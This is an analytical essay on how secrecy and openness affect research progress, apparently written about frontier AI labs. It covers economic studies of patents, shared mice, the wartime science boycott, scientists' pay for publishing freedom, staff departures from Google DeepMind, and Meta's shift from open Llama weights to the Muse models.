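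*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied a change towards openness. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Follow-on research on these mice increased significantly compared with research on mice that the agreements did not cover, mainly because scientists, many of them new to the area, explored a wider range of questions. The agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The same may not be true of companies, because academics usually have more to gain from sharing.

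The loss of foreign research can also hurt leading scientists. The First World War cut contact between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers (Germany and its allies), and a boycott of Central scientists prolonged the break. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

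The quality of the missing research mattered. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. This is relevant to AI because frontier labs probably withhold their most useful results first. But war also disrupted science in other ways. The comparison removes disruptions that affected all scientists equally, but it doesn't remove any that affected scientists with foreign connections more.

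### The effects compared

The table separates the effects on people who might build on an idea from those on the person or firm that had it.

| Study | Change | Follow-on work by outsiders | Owner of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Contestants shared code | Best score up 41%; approaches down 30% | Hours worked down 29%; submissions each down 57% |
| Gross | Government imposed secrecy | Patents from 1945 nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer; no detectable effect for contractors | Chance of patenting in the same technology down 27 points (standard error 9) |
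| Hegde and colleagues | Publication 1.5 to 2 years sooner | Citations up 14.7% | Research spending up 4% for each 16 months of faster publication |
| Furman and colleagues | New patent library | Local patenting up 8–20% | Not measured |
| Williams | Celera held rights for up to 2 years | Research and products down 20–30% | Not measured |
| Murray and colleagues | Easier access to mice | More research, on more varied questions | No fall in new mice |
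| Iaria and colleagues | War and boycott cut off foreign science | Output down, twice as much for users of the top 1% as of the top 3% | Not measured |

Three of these results give rough estimates of how much secrecy slows progress. If openness increases follow-on work by 14.7 per cent, secrecy reduces it by 1 − 1/1.147, or 13 per cent. The same calculation gives 7 to 17 per cent for the patent libraries, while Williams's estimate is already expressed as a reduction, of 20 to 30 per cent. These estimates depend on citations, patents and papers being reasonable measures of progress.

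These studies also compare one part of a field with another, so the difference they measure could be quite different from the loss to the whole field. Suppose a restricted gene attracts 75 papers while a similar public gene attracts 100. The field has lost 25 papers if the scientists who would have written them did no other research, but it may have lost very little if they studied other genes instead.

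However, most of these studies concern a small amount of secrecy in a mostly open field. Wartime inventors could still read most new patents, and geneticists could use the genes the public project had sequenced. When many organisations withhold their best ideas at once, researchers have fewer substitutes for each idea, and the loss could be much larger, as in the earlier model of shared ideas.

### Evidence in favour of secrecy

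The contest suggests that secrecy can make people work harder and try more approaches. The extra effort would matter less if the closed group had wasted most of it. The variety could have been valuable if the best solution had required an approach that scored badly at first, because the open group might have abandoned that approach too soon.

Earlier publication of patents had a similar drawback. Hegde and colleagues (2018) found in *Patent publication and technology spillovers*, an earlier version of their study, that new patents became less original, narrower in scope, and smaller advances on previous work. Inventors who knew more about one another's projects built on them in smaller steps. Patent or citation counts could therefore rise even if each invention contributed less.

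The mouse study found that openness increased variety, perhaps because scientists used the mice to answer their own questions. The contestants all worked on the same problem with the same scoring system, so copying the leader was a good strategy. Frontier labs also compete on many of the same benchmarks, and they might converge as the open group did if they published their training methods. Access to a model's weights is more like access to the mice, since people can use the weights for purposes the developer never considered.

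The contest suggests that publication can itself draw people towards whatever is already working. This complicates François Chollet's complaint that OpenAI both ended open publication and drew everyone into work on large language models.

The loss of effort under openness is less likely to carry over to AI labs. Most contestants could easily do something else with their time, and the top weekly prize was only $500. A frontier lab has expensive chips, and employees and customers to keep, so openness probably wouldn't make it give up research as readily, though it might still spend less on it.

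### How far the results apply to frontier labs

Publication seems to matter most to people who have no other good source of information. The patent libraries stopped helping once inventors could use the internet. In the study of earlier publication, foreign inventors gained more than Americans, and the effect was larger when the twin patent was in Japanese than when it was European. The effect was smallest for applications that an international system already sent to patent offices around the world.

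Frontier labs also learn from leaks, new employees and their rivals' products, so they are more like Gross's wartime contractors, for whom secrecy had no detectable effect on citations, than like an inventor far from a patent library. But the contractors could share information with official permission, whereas an AI lab tries to stop its employees from sharing anything. Leaks may convey the general idea of a method without the details that make it work.

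Fast rediscovery should reduce the loss further. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. If we assume, as a rough guide, that the effect of secrecy on citations is proportional to how long it lasts, and publishing 18 to 24 months earlier raises citations by 14.7 per cent, then publishing four months earlier would raise them by only 2 or 3 per cent. But AI methods go out of date much faster than most patented inventions, so a four-month delay probably does more harm in AI. Results less visible than o1 may also stay secret for longer.

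The scientific boycott is a reason not to dismiss the cost of secrecy altogether. The most productive scientists had colleagues, resources and a good understanding of their fields, yet their output fell more than other scientists' in absolute terms, though not necessarily in proportion, since they had more output to lose. This suggests that talented researchers can't fully replace the best work of others on their own.

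### Large and small research groups

None of the seven studies compares a well-funded field with a small one, as a test of the asymmetry claim would require. Gross comes closest, comparing firms within the same secrecy programme. The table gives the change in a firm's chance of patenting in an affected technology between 1946 and 1950 if all, rather than none, of its wartime applications in that technology became secret.

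| Type of firm | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | 15 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | 14 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | 11 |
| Wartime research contract | +12 | 17 |

Small firms lost about 45 points more than large ones, with a standard error of roughly 20, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Firms without government contracts also did worse than those with them. This pattern supports the asymmetry claim if small alignment groups depend on published work as small firms depended on their patents. The evidence is weaker on whether firms patented anything at all. On that measure, small firms were 47 points less likely to patent and large ones 31 points less likely, a difference well within the margin of error.

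More importantly, these figures show what happened to firms when the government made their own inventions secret, but the asymmetry claim is about researchers who can't read other people's work. A small firm may have suffered more simply because it had fewer other products to sell, which has nothing to do with how much it learned from its competitors.

A closer test could use the 1999 law to examine whether earlier publication increased follow-on work more in technologies with a few poorly funded inventors than in those with many well-funded ones. The study would need to measure each group's output after it gained access, because a published patent's citation count combines citations from both groups. Small and large technologies also differ in how quickly inventors can test ideas, so the study would have to compare technologies with similar testing speeds.

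## Why research companies publish: absorbing outside knowledge and recruiting

The studies of patents and genes mostly measured what other people lose when somebody withholds an idea, but a company deciding whether to publish cares more about what it would lose itself. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and found five incentives for firms to publish: gaining access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting their intellectual property strategy, building their reputation and selling products. Outside knowledge and recruitment matter most here, because losing either would probably slow a lab's own research.

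### Absorptive capacity

Some firms can make more use of an openly published paper than others. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they understood the concepts better. Similarly, a lab that has trained many large models can judge whether a new optimiser is worth testing, while a company that has never trained one will struggle to. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps the firm understand other people's research.

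Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put this idea into a model. In simplified notation, the knowledge a firm gains is

z = M + γ(θS + T)

M is the firm's own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of S that becomes available to others, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. The firm can use only a fraction, γ, of what is available. This fraction is its absorptive capacity, and it rises as the firm does more research.

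Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab and its four rivals each do 100 units of research, universities supply another 100, θ is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. The lab gains 100 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 400 + 100), or 280 units. If its rivals become secretive and θ falls to 0.1, it gains only 184. If its rivals stay open but its absorptive capacity, γ, halves, it gains 190.

Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers, the benefits a firm gets from research that others paid for, can encourage research as well as discourage it, because a firm has more reason to invest in understanding others' work when there is more to learn from it. Secrecy weakens this incentive, which offsets some of the extra investment that secrecy might otherwise cause. The effect is probably small for frontier labs, which have many other reasons to do research.

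The equation has no term for whether the firm itself publishes. A lab that works in secret has the same M as one that publishes, and θ depends on what its rivals do. Absorptive capacity explains why a firm has to do research to use other people's, but showing that it also has to publish requires a further argument.

### Exchange, criticism and credibility

The economist Nathan Rosenberg supplied part of that argument in a 1990 article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* According to AcaWiki's summary, taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to stay in touch with it. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*, describes how this could work. Much technical knowledge is tacit, which means people have it but haven't written it down. Researchers exchange it through a kind of barter, and a firm's papers show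 others that the firm has knowledge to trade.

A closed lab can read public papers without offering anything in return, so it needs to trade information only for what the papers leave out, such as failed experiments and the settings that made a method work. Its researchers can also learn some of this without publishing, because they often know people at rival labs from university or earlier jobs. Ben Cottier's sources agreed that information about unreleased models sometimes passes between researchers this way. Getting people to talk is probably easy for a well-known researcher at a secretive lab, but may be harder for a younger one with no public papers.

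Cohen and Levinthal also warn that people who work closely together develop, over time, a shared language that makes them efficient but can make outside ideas harder to take in. They suggest this may explain a finding by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. At the extreme, a group dismisses ideas because it did not invent them. A firm can appoint a few people to follow outside research and pass on what matters, but in a field that changes quickly it is hard to know in advance who will need which idea. Cohen and Levinthal therefore recommend exposing many employees to outside work. A lab could do this by sending people to conferences to listen, though they might learn less than researchers who can discuss their own results there.

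Lim (2000), a doctoral thesis, treats links to outside scientists as one of several sources of absorptive capacity (a firm's ability to use outside knowledge), along with the firm's own research. It finds that absorptive capacity varies by industry, scientific area and stage of development, so evidence from other industries can't establish how much a frontier lab needs such links.

A firm that publishes its research also gets free criticism of it. DeepMind, for example, paid for the experiments that corrected OpenAI's published rule for dividing compute between model size and data. But OpenAI's rivals learned of the mistake at the same time, so the correction gave OpenAI no advantage over them.

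Credibility seems a weaker reason for frontier labs to publish. Rosenberg noted that basic research can show buyers that a firm is competent, especially in markets where a government is the only customer. AI labs can show competence by releasing a model for customers to try. Publishing helps more when customers can't verify a claim by using the product. When DeepSeek submitted R1 to peer review, for example, it had to address the suspicion that it had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples.

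### Research that helps rivals

A firm has to weigh these benefits against the help that publishing gives its competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, looked at how companies respond to this trade-off. The data in their earlier draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), cover 800,000 papers published by publicly listed American companies between 1980 and 2015, and the patents that later cited them. Citations in a company's own patents suggest that it used the research, while citations in a rival's patents suggest that the research helped the rival.

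Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it. Over the period, both companies' own patents and their rivals' patents cited their research more often, but citations from rivals grew faster. Arora and colleagues think this may help explain why large American companies have shifted their spending from research to development. By 2018, only a fifth of the $337 billion that American businesses spent on research and development went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

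A study that tracks research through papers can't easily tell whether a company has cut its research or just stopped publishing it. Frontier AI labs seem to have responded to rivals using their research by hiding results, since they have greatly increased their research spending while publishing less about their best models. The difference matters because if the labs had cut their research instead, secrecy could help restore it.

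### What scientists give up to publish

Many scientists want to publish, so a firm that forbids it may have to pay them more. This is hard to detect by comparing salaries, because the best scientists can get both high pay and freedom to publish. For example, suppose two biologists each have one offer from a firm that allows publication and one from a firm that doesn't. The first is offered $60,000 with publication and $80,000 without, and she takes the $80,000. The second, who is more sought after, is offered $90,000 with publication and $120,000 without, and he takes the $90,000 so that he can publish. Someone who saw only the jobs they took would conclude that firms that allow publication pay more, though each biologist's offer with publication was 25 per cent lower.

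The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing different job offers to the same person. Williams (2015) describes the design in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a long-term one. His main sample contained 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue existing research.

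Openness could affect pay in either direction. In a version of the model that Williams gives, a scientist's wage is

wage = A·b + A(φg − t)P

The scientist's ability is A, each unit of ability is worth b to a firm that forbids publication, and P is 1 if the firm allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. Openness may make a scientist more productive by g, and the firm passes on a share φ of that gain to the scientist. But scientists will accept t less in pay to be able to publish. The open firm pays a lower wage only if t is larger than φg.

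Stern found that science-oriented jobs paid less when he compared offers made to the same person, even when he left out academic jobs. This difference did not appear when he compared pay across different people. His 1999 working paper estimated that firms that allowed publication offered about 25 per cent less on average. Scientists may value publishing even more than this discount suggests, because in the model they also receive a share of the productivity gain, which offsets part of the discount.

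The sample is small, and the comparison assumes that employers were equally serious about every offer. Stern checked this by comparing offers that people accepted with ones they rejected, and found them similar. Firms that allow publication may also offer more interesting work or more independence, which would explain some of the pay discount. Young biologists may also accept lower pay because papers help them get a better job later.

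The average discount also hides large differences between people. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about jobs in industry that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who wanted to publish mainly to improve their job prospects asked for less extra pay than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money can more easily replace a career benefit. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more. A secretive lab can therefore fill its posts without paying everyone a large premium, but it may lose some of the best candidates unless it pays them well above the average.

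### Recruitment in AI

Papers help companies find AI researchers as well as attract them. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A researcher who can't publish is therefore less visible to other employers. This visibility also makes publishing riskier for a company, because rivals can use its papers to find people to hire.

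Firms also seem to use papers to attract recruits. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* combined 200 million American job advertisements with 1.1 million publications and found that firms published more AI papers when they were recruiting, mainly in the fields where they wanted people. Ahmed argues that researchers, who prefer to publish, have more bargaining power when they are scarce. But firms that hire more researchers will also tend to write more papers whatever their policy, so the result depends on how well the study separates this effect from a change in policy. If Ahmed is right, labs should have published more as competition for researchers intensified after 2022. They published less about their main models, so they either had stronger reasons for secrecy or found other ways to satisfy their staff.

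DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has defended openness partly on these grounds. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that secrecy gives only a temporary lead over rivals and that DeepSeek loses nothing important by publishing. He added that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive. LeCun made a similar claim while he was at Meta. Neither offered evidence that openness had persuaded particular recruits to join, and both were promoting their own company's policy. Liang's claim is more plausible for a company like DeepSeek than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because DeepSeek could not offer researchers shares in those two labs.

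### Departures from Google DeepMind

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports for Fortune that the lab restricted publication and then found it harder to keep its staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, found that DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which the press first reported in April 2025. Zeki's researchers think these rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

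The table shows where people who left DeepMind in the past year went and how fast each lab's research and engineering staff has been growing.

| Lab | Share of DeepMind's leavers | Hires per departure | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Meta | 21% | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| OpenAI | 14% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | – | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

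If people had left mainly to publish, most of them should have gone somewhere more open. At least 35 per cent went to Meta or OpenAI, both of which ranked below Google in the 2025 transparency index. Some people may have gained freedom by moving to Anthropic, which publishes a lot about safety and interpretability but discloses little about how it trains its models. But the index is only a rough guide to how freely a company's researchers may publish, and the figures leave out the 40 per cent who went elsewhere. Some of DeepMind's best-known scientists left to start companies, which gave them more control over their work and a large financial stake.

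The five current and former employees who explained the departures to Nolan mentioned large cash offers, shares in companies not yet public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Because that complaint is about product work rather than the new publication rules, DeepMind might have lost the same people even if it had let them publish everything.

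Some of the change is also what one would expect as a lab matures. If a lab's staff grows at a rate g and a proportion a of them leave each year, the number of hires per departure is

1 + g/a

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which could reflect slower growth, more departures or both. For example, a lab that loses 5 per cent of its staff each year would make 12 hires per departure if it grew by 55 per cent, but only 2 if it grew by 5 per cent. Transfers may also have inflated the 2023 figure, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind that April.

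DeepMind's share of hires could likewise have fallen because others hired more. Zeki found that hiring across the sector grew by 23 per cent a year. If it grew at that rate in Europe and the neighbouring regions for three years, DeepMind's own hires there would have fallen by only about 30 per cent, even though its share fell by more than 60 per cent.

One of Zeki's findings seems to fit better with the idea that the publication rules led researchers to leave. The rules were strictest for generative AI, and specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. DeepMind probably still gained such specialists overall, though Nolan calls this a net loss. If it hired two people for every one who left, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left. Rivals also most want to hire these specialists, so they might have left at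 the same rate without the rules.

On this evidence, tighter publication rules may have contributed to the departures, but pay, equity and the shift towards products explain them at least as well. A better test would compare how departure rates changed after the new rules among DeepMind researchers whose papers were covered and among others with equally good outside offers whose papers were not.

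### Whether money can replace publication

If Stern's 25 per cent discount applied to AI researchers, a lab that paid $1 million a year to someone who could publish would have to pay $1.33 million to someone who couldn't. For 1,000 researchers, secrecy would cost $333 million a year, about 7 per cent of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A lab that size could easily pay that to keep a valuable method from its rivals. Universities and small companies couldn't pay such a premium, so the chance to publish remains one of the few things they can offer researchers.

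Labs may also need to offer less extra pay than they once did to get researchers to accept limits on publishing. In 2013, Google bought the start-up Geoffrey Hinton had built out of his university lab and hired him and two of his students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes this as the start of a broader shift in AI research from universities to large technology companies. Recruits who came straight from universities were used to publishing. Frontier labs now hire many people from one another, and those recruits have already accepted restrictions at their previous jobs.

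Higher pay doesn't fully make up for being unable to publish. A researcher who is already rich may care more about recognition, and a raise won't make unpublished results known to other scientists. A secretive lab will also tend to attract people who care less about publishing. That might do little harm to a project with a clear goal, but it could leave the lab with fewer people who follow research outside their own team.

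### Learning without contributing

A closed lab can also learn by hiring. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records to trace the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023, and found that firms benefited substantially from other firms' investments in AI. Most of these companies presumably used AI in ordinary business, and frontier labs may try harder to stop departing staff from taking secrets with them. But new employees can bring skill and judgement without revealing secrets, and California, where several of the labs are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, from Google, where he had been a leader of the Gemini models.

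At the growth rates in the table, at least 49 per cent of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, and 60 per cent of Anthropic's, would have joined within the past year, compared with 21 per cent at DeepMind. A closed lab with so many newcomers is unlikely to lose touch with outside research as quickly as the groups that Katz and Allen studied. Once its growth slows, it will depend more on other ways of learning, and by then most of its newcomers may come from equally secretive labs.

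For now, a frontier lab can probably use outside research without publishing much of its own, because it does enough research to understand what others publish and can afford to hire the people who wrote it. But this can't work if every organisation does it. Miserocchi and colleagues followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI researchers towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Whenever a lab hires a productive academic and stops that person from publishing, every other lab loses the papers they would have written.

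## Meta's open-weights strategy and its results

Meta is the only large American company to bet publicly that openness would speed up its own AI work. From 2023 to 2025 it gave away the weights of its Llama language models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why he expected Meta to benefit. In April 2026 Meta released a major model without its weights for the first time. Four months later it resumed releasing weights, but not those of its best model.

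### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg made his case in July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and had given investors several of the same reasons on an earnings call that February. He expected five benefits:

- Outside developers would improve Llama and the software for running it, and Meta could use their improvements.
- If the industry adopted Llama as a standard, other companies' tools and chips would work well with Meta's systems.
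- Both of these would lower Meta's costs. Zuckerberg's precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shares designs for servers and data centres. He said it had saved the company billions of dollars.
- Researchers would prefer an employer that let other people use their work.
- Meta would not have to build its products on a rival's model. He compared this risk to Apple's control over what Meta's apps can do on an iPhone.

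He also argued that releasing a model gave little away, because competitors would soon have something similar. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to disrupt the companies ahead of it. Both accounts could be true, since a company that is behind has less to lose by sharing.

Meta also had less to lose from releasing its weights because it makes its money from advertising. PPC Land puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing a model's weights helps outsiders find ways to run it 5 per cent more cheaply, but reduces its developer's revenue from selling access by 10 per cent. A company that spends $10 billion a year running the model in its own apps, and sells no access, saves $500 million. A company with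 the same costs and $15 billion in access sales also saves $500 million, but loses $1.5 billion in revenue.

Releasing a model can still hurt an advertising company if a rival uses it to attract users. To guard against this, Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

### From Llama to Muse

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
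| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers, but soon leaked | Research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Commercial use, except by the largest companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Similar, but developers could also train other models on its output |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Llama licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own apps, with a private preview for partners |
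| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid access |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Large companies need a separate agreement to sell access |

Llama 3.1 was probably the high point of the strategy. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta described it as competitive with the best closed models. Llama 4 went badly. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that some of its published scores came from unreleased, specialised versions that did better than the public one. Critics also accused Meta of training the model on the test questions, though Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta executive denied this. Because anyone could download Llama 4, outsiders could compare the real model with the advertised one more easily than if it had been closed.

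Meta then reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of advanced AI. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that the company might release less.

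Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. In a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, he said that Meta's product team had been under pressure to move quickly and had chosen safe, proven methods over newer ideas from its researchers. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4. LeCun had reasons to be critical, as the reorganisation had placed him under Wang and his new company was pursuing an approach he thought Meta had neglected. He had also been Meta's main advocate of openness, and he did not blame openness for Llama 4.

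Quartz (2026) reports that the new team spent nine months on Muse Spark and kept its architecture and code secret. At first, even paying customers could not use it, so it was more restricted than rivals' closed models. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would "resume releasing some open source models". Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, the same day. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

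Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced what appears to be that model on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for any one token. By then Meta had newer models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier, and Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would open that model's weights. Meta had also launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports Wang as saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance.

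### What Meta kept unpublished

Meta did not always explain how to produce the weights it released. The paper on the first Llama listed the sources of its training data and the share from each. In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta over its use of their books, relying partly on that list. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix from public sources.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the paper on Llama 3.1, is much more open about methods. It gives the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion), the compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's), the main training settings and the hardware failures that interrupted the run. It also reports that half the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. But it does not name the sources, and Meta did not release the data, so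 a rival could learn a lot from the paper but could not repeat the training run.

Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, published more freely than the teams behind its products. In April 2024 FAIR published its own version of multi-token prediction, a technique that DeepSeek later used in V4. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced trained models that used the technique, licensed only for non-commercial research. A competitor could therefore use the method but not the weights, the reverse of what an open-weight release without a paper would allow.

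Muse Glimmer's training also depended on Muse Spark, a larger, closed model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* explains that Meta first trained Glimmer by logit distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the probability that the larger one gives to every possible next token. If Muse Spark gives "car" a probability of 60 per cent and "truck" 30 per cent, Glimmer learns both figures, whereas ordinary training would show it only the word that came next. Meta then trained Glimmer on longer texts and examples of agents at work, and finished with more distillation and reinforcement learning. When Glimmer came out, outsiders could follow this outline but could not run Muse Spark themselves to get the probabilities.

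### Outside improvements and lower costs

Zuckerberg expected outside improvements to help Meta, and the best candidates for techniques that outsiders developed on Llama and Meta later used are programs for running models. In March 2023, weeks after the first Llama, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run it on an ordinary laptop. He and other volunteers developed it into a standard tool for running many companies' models. When Meta released Glimmer, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced that llama.cpp, vLLM and several other programs would support the model from the first day. Muse Spark Open works with them too. Meta benefits from a tool that exists because of Llama, although llama.cpp mainly helps other people run Meta's models and may do little for Meta's own data centres.

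For Muse Spark Open, Meta also contributed faster code for certain calculations to SGLang, another free program for running models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports Meta's claim that these calculations run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast, but the whole system only 3 per cent faster on one AMD chip. Improvements from outsiders that look impressive on their own could likewise save Meta only a few per cent.

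Even a small percentage saving would be worth a lot to Meta. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. A 1 per cent saving would be about $1.4 billion. Outsiders would struggle to detect a saving of that size in Meta's accounts, so the lack of a visible saving is weak evidence that there was none.

It is harder to show that Meta adopted outsiders' improvements to the models themselves. To train Llama 3.1, Meta used direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences, which Stanford researchers had published in 2023. But Meta could have read their paper even if it had never released any weights. An improvement counts as a benefit of Meta's openness only if the people who made it needed Llama to do so.

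DeepSeek provided one in January 2025. Two of the smaller models it released with R1 were versions of Llama trained on R1's reasoning examples. Meta could download them and see its own model reasoning step by step. Yet according to Fortune (2026), Meta's first reasoning model was Muse Spark, which came out 15 months later. Meta may have learned from DeepSeek's models in the meantime, but it was slow to turn anything it learned into a product. This fits LeCun's complaint about the product team, and Cohen and Levinthal's point that a firm needs the ability to use outside knowledge as well as access to it.

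### A common standard and independence from rivals

Llama became a standard for a while. Zuckerberg announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded it a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. The download count overstates the number of users, because one developer or automated system can download a model many times. But The Next Web (2026) describes Llama as the foundation for thousands of applications, research projects and competing products.

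Meta lost this position once other companies released better models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judges Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but behind the best Chinese ones. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Developers can switch models fairly easily, so a model probably has to stay good to remain a standard. Meta's PyTorch has lasted much longer, perhaps because researchers have written so much code that depends on it.

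Meta also gave up some of the benefits of having Llama as a standard. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls Muse a clean break from Llama. If Muse's design differs a lot from Llama's, tools others had adapted to Llama would be less useful to Meta.

Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be independent of its rivals, and Meta does run its assistant on its own models. But it continued to do so after it closed them. Building a good model gives a company independence whether or not it releases the weights. The independence argument supports openness only if Meta needed outside help to keep its model competitive, and Muse Spark suggests that it didn't. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model ranked among the top five on an index of many tests when it came out.

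### Recruitment

In 2025 Meta offered some of the highest pay in the industry while still releasing the weights of its main models. If openness strongly attracted researchers, Meta should have been able to hire well without paying more than closed labs. The offers suggest that openness was not enough to attract the few people Meta most wanted after Llama 4's poor reception. Openness may still have helped it hire less famous researchers, or led the best ones to ask for slightly less pay.

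If Zuckerberg was right, closing Muse Spark should also have made recruitment harder. Yet a fifth of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to autumn 2026 went to Meta, even though Meta's best models were closed for much of that time. High pay may have outweighed the change in policy, or the recruits may not have cared about it.

### Selling access

The argument that Meta loses little by giving models away has weakened as Meta has begun to sell them. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that the company opened its first paid service for developers in July 2026. According to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, finance chief Susan Li expects the AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027, and Zuckerberg said Meta would try to make money from its Muse agent sooner than it usually does with new products.

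Muse Spark Open's licence protects this new business. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company with more than $20 million in revenue over the past year must sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model, whereas DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Meta still lets developers train smaller models on the model's output, so it seems more worried about other companies reselling the model than about researchers learning from it.

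### Why Meta changed course

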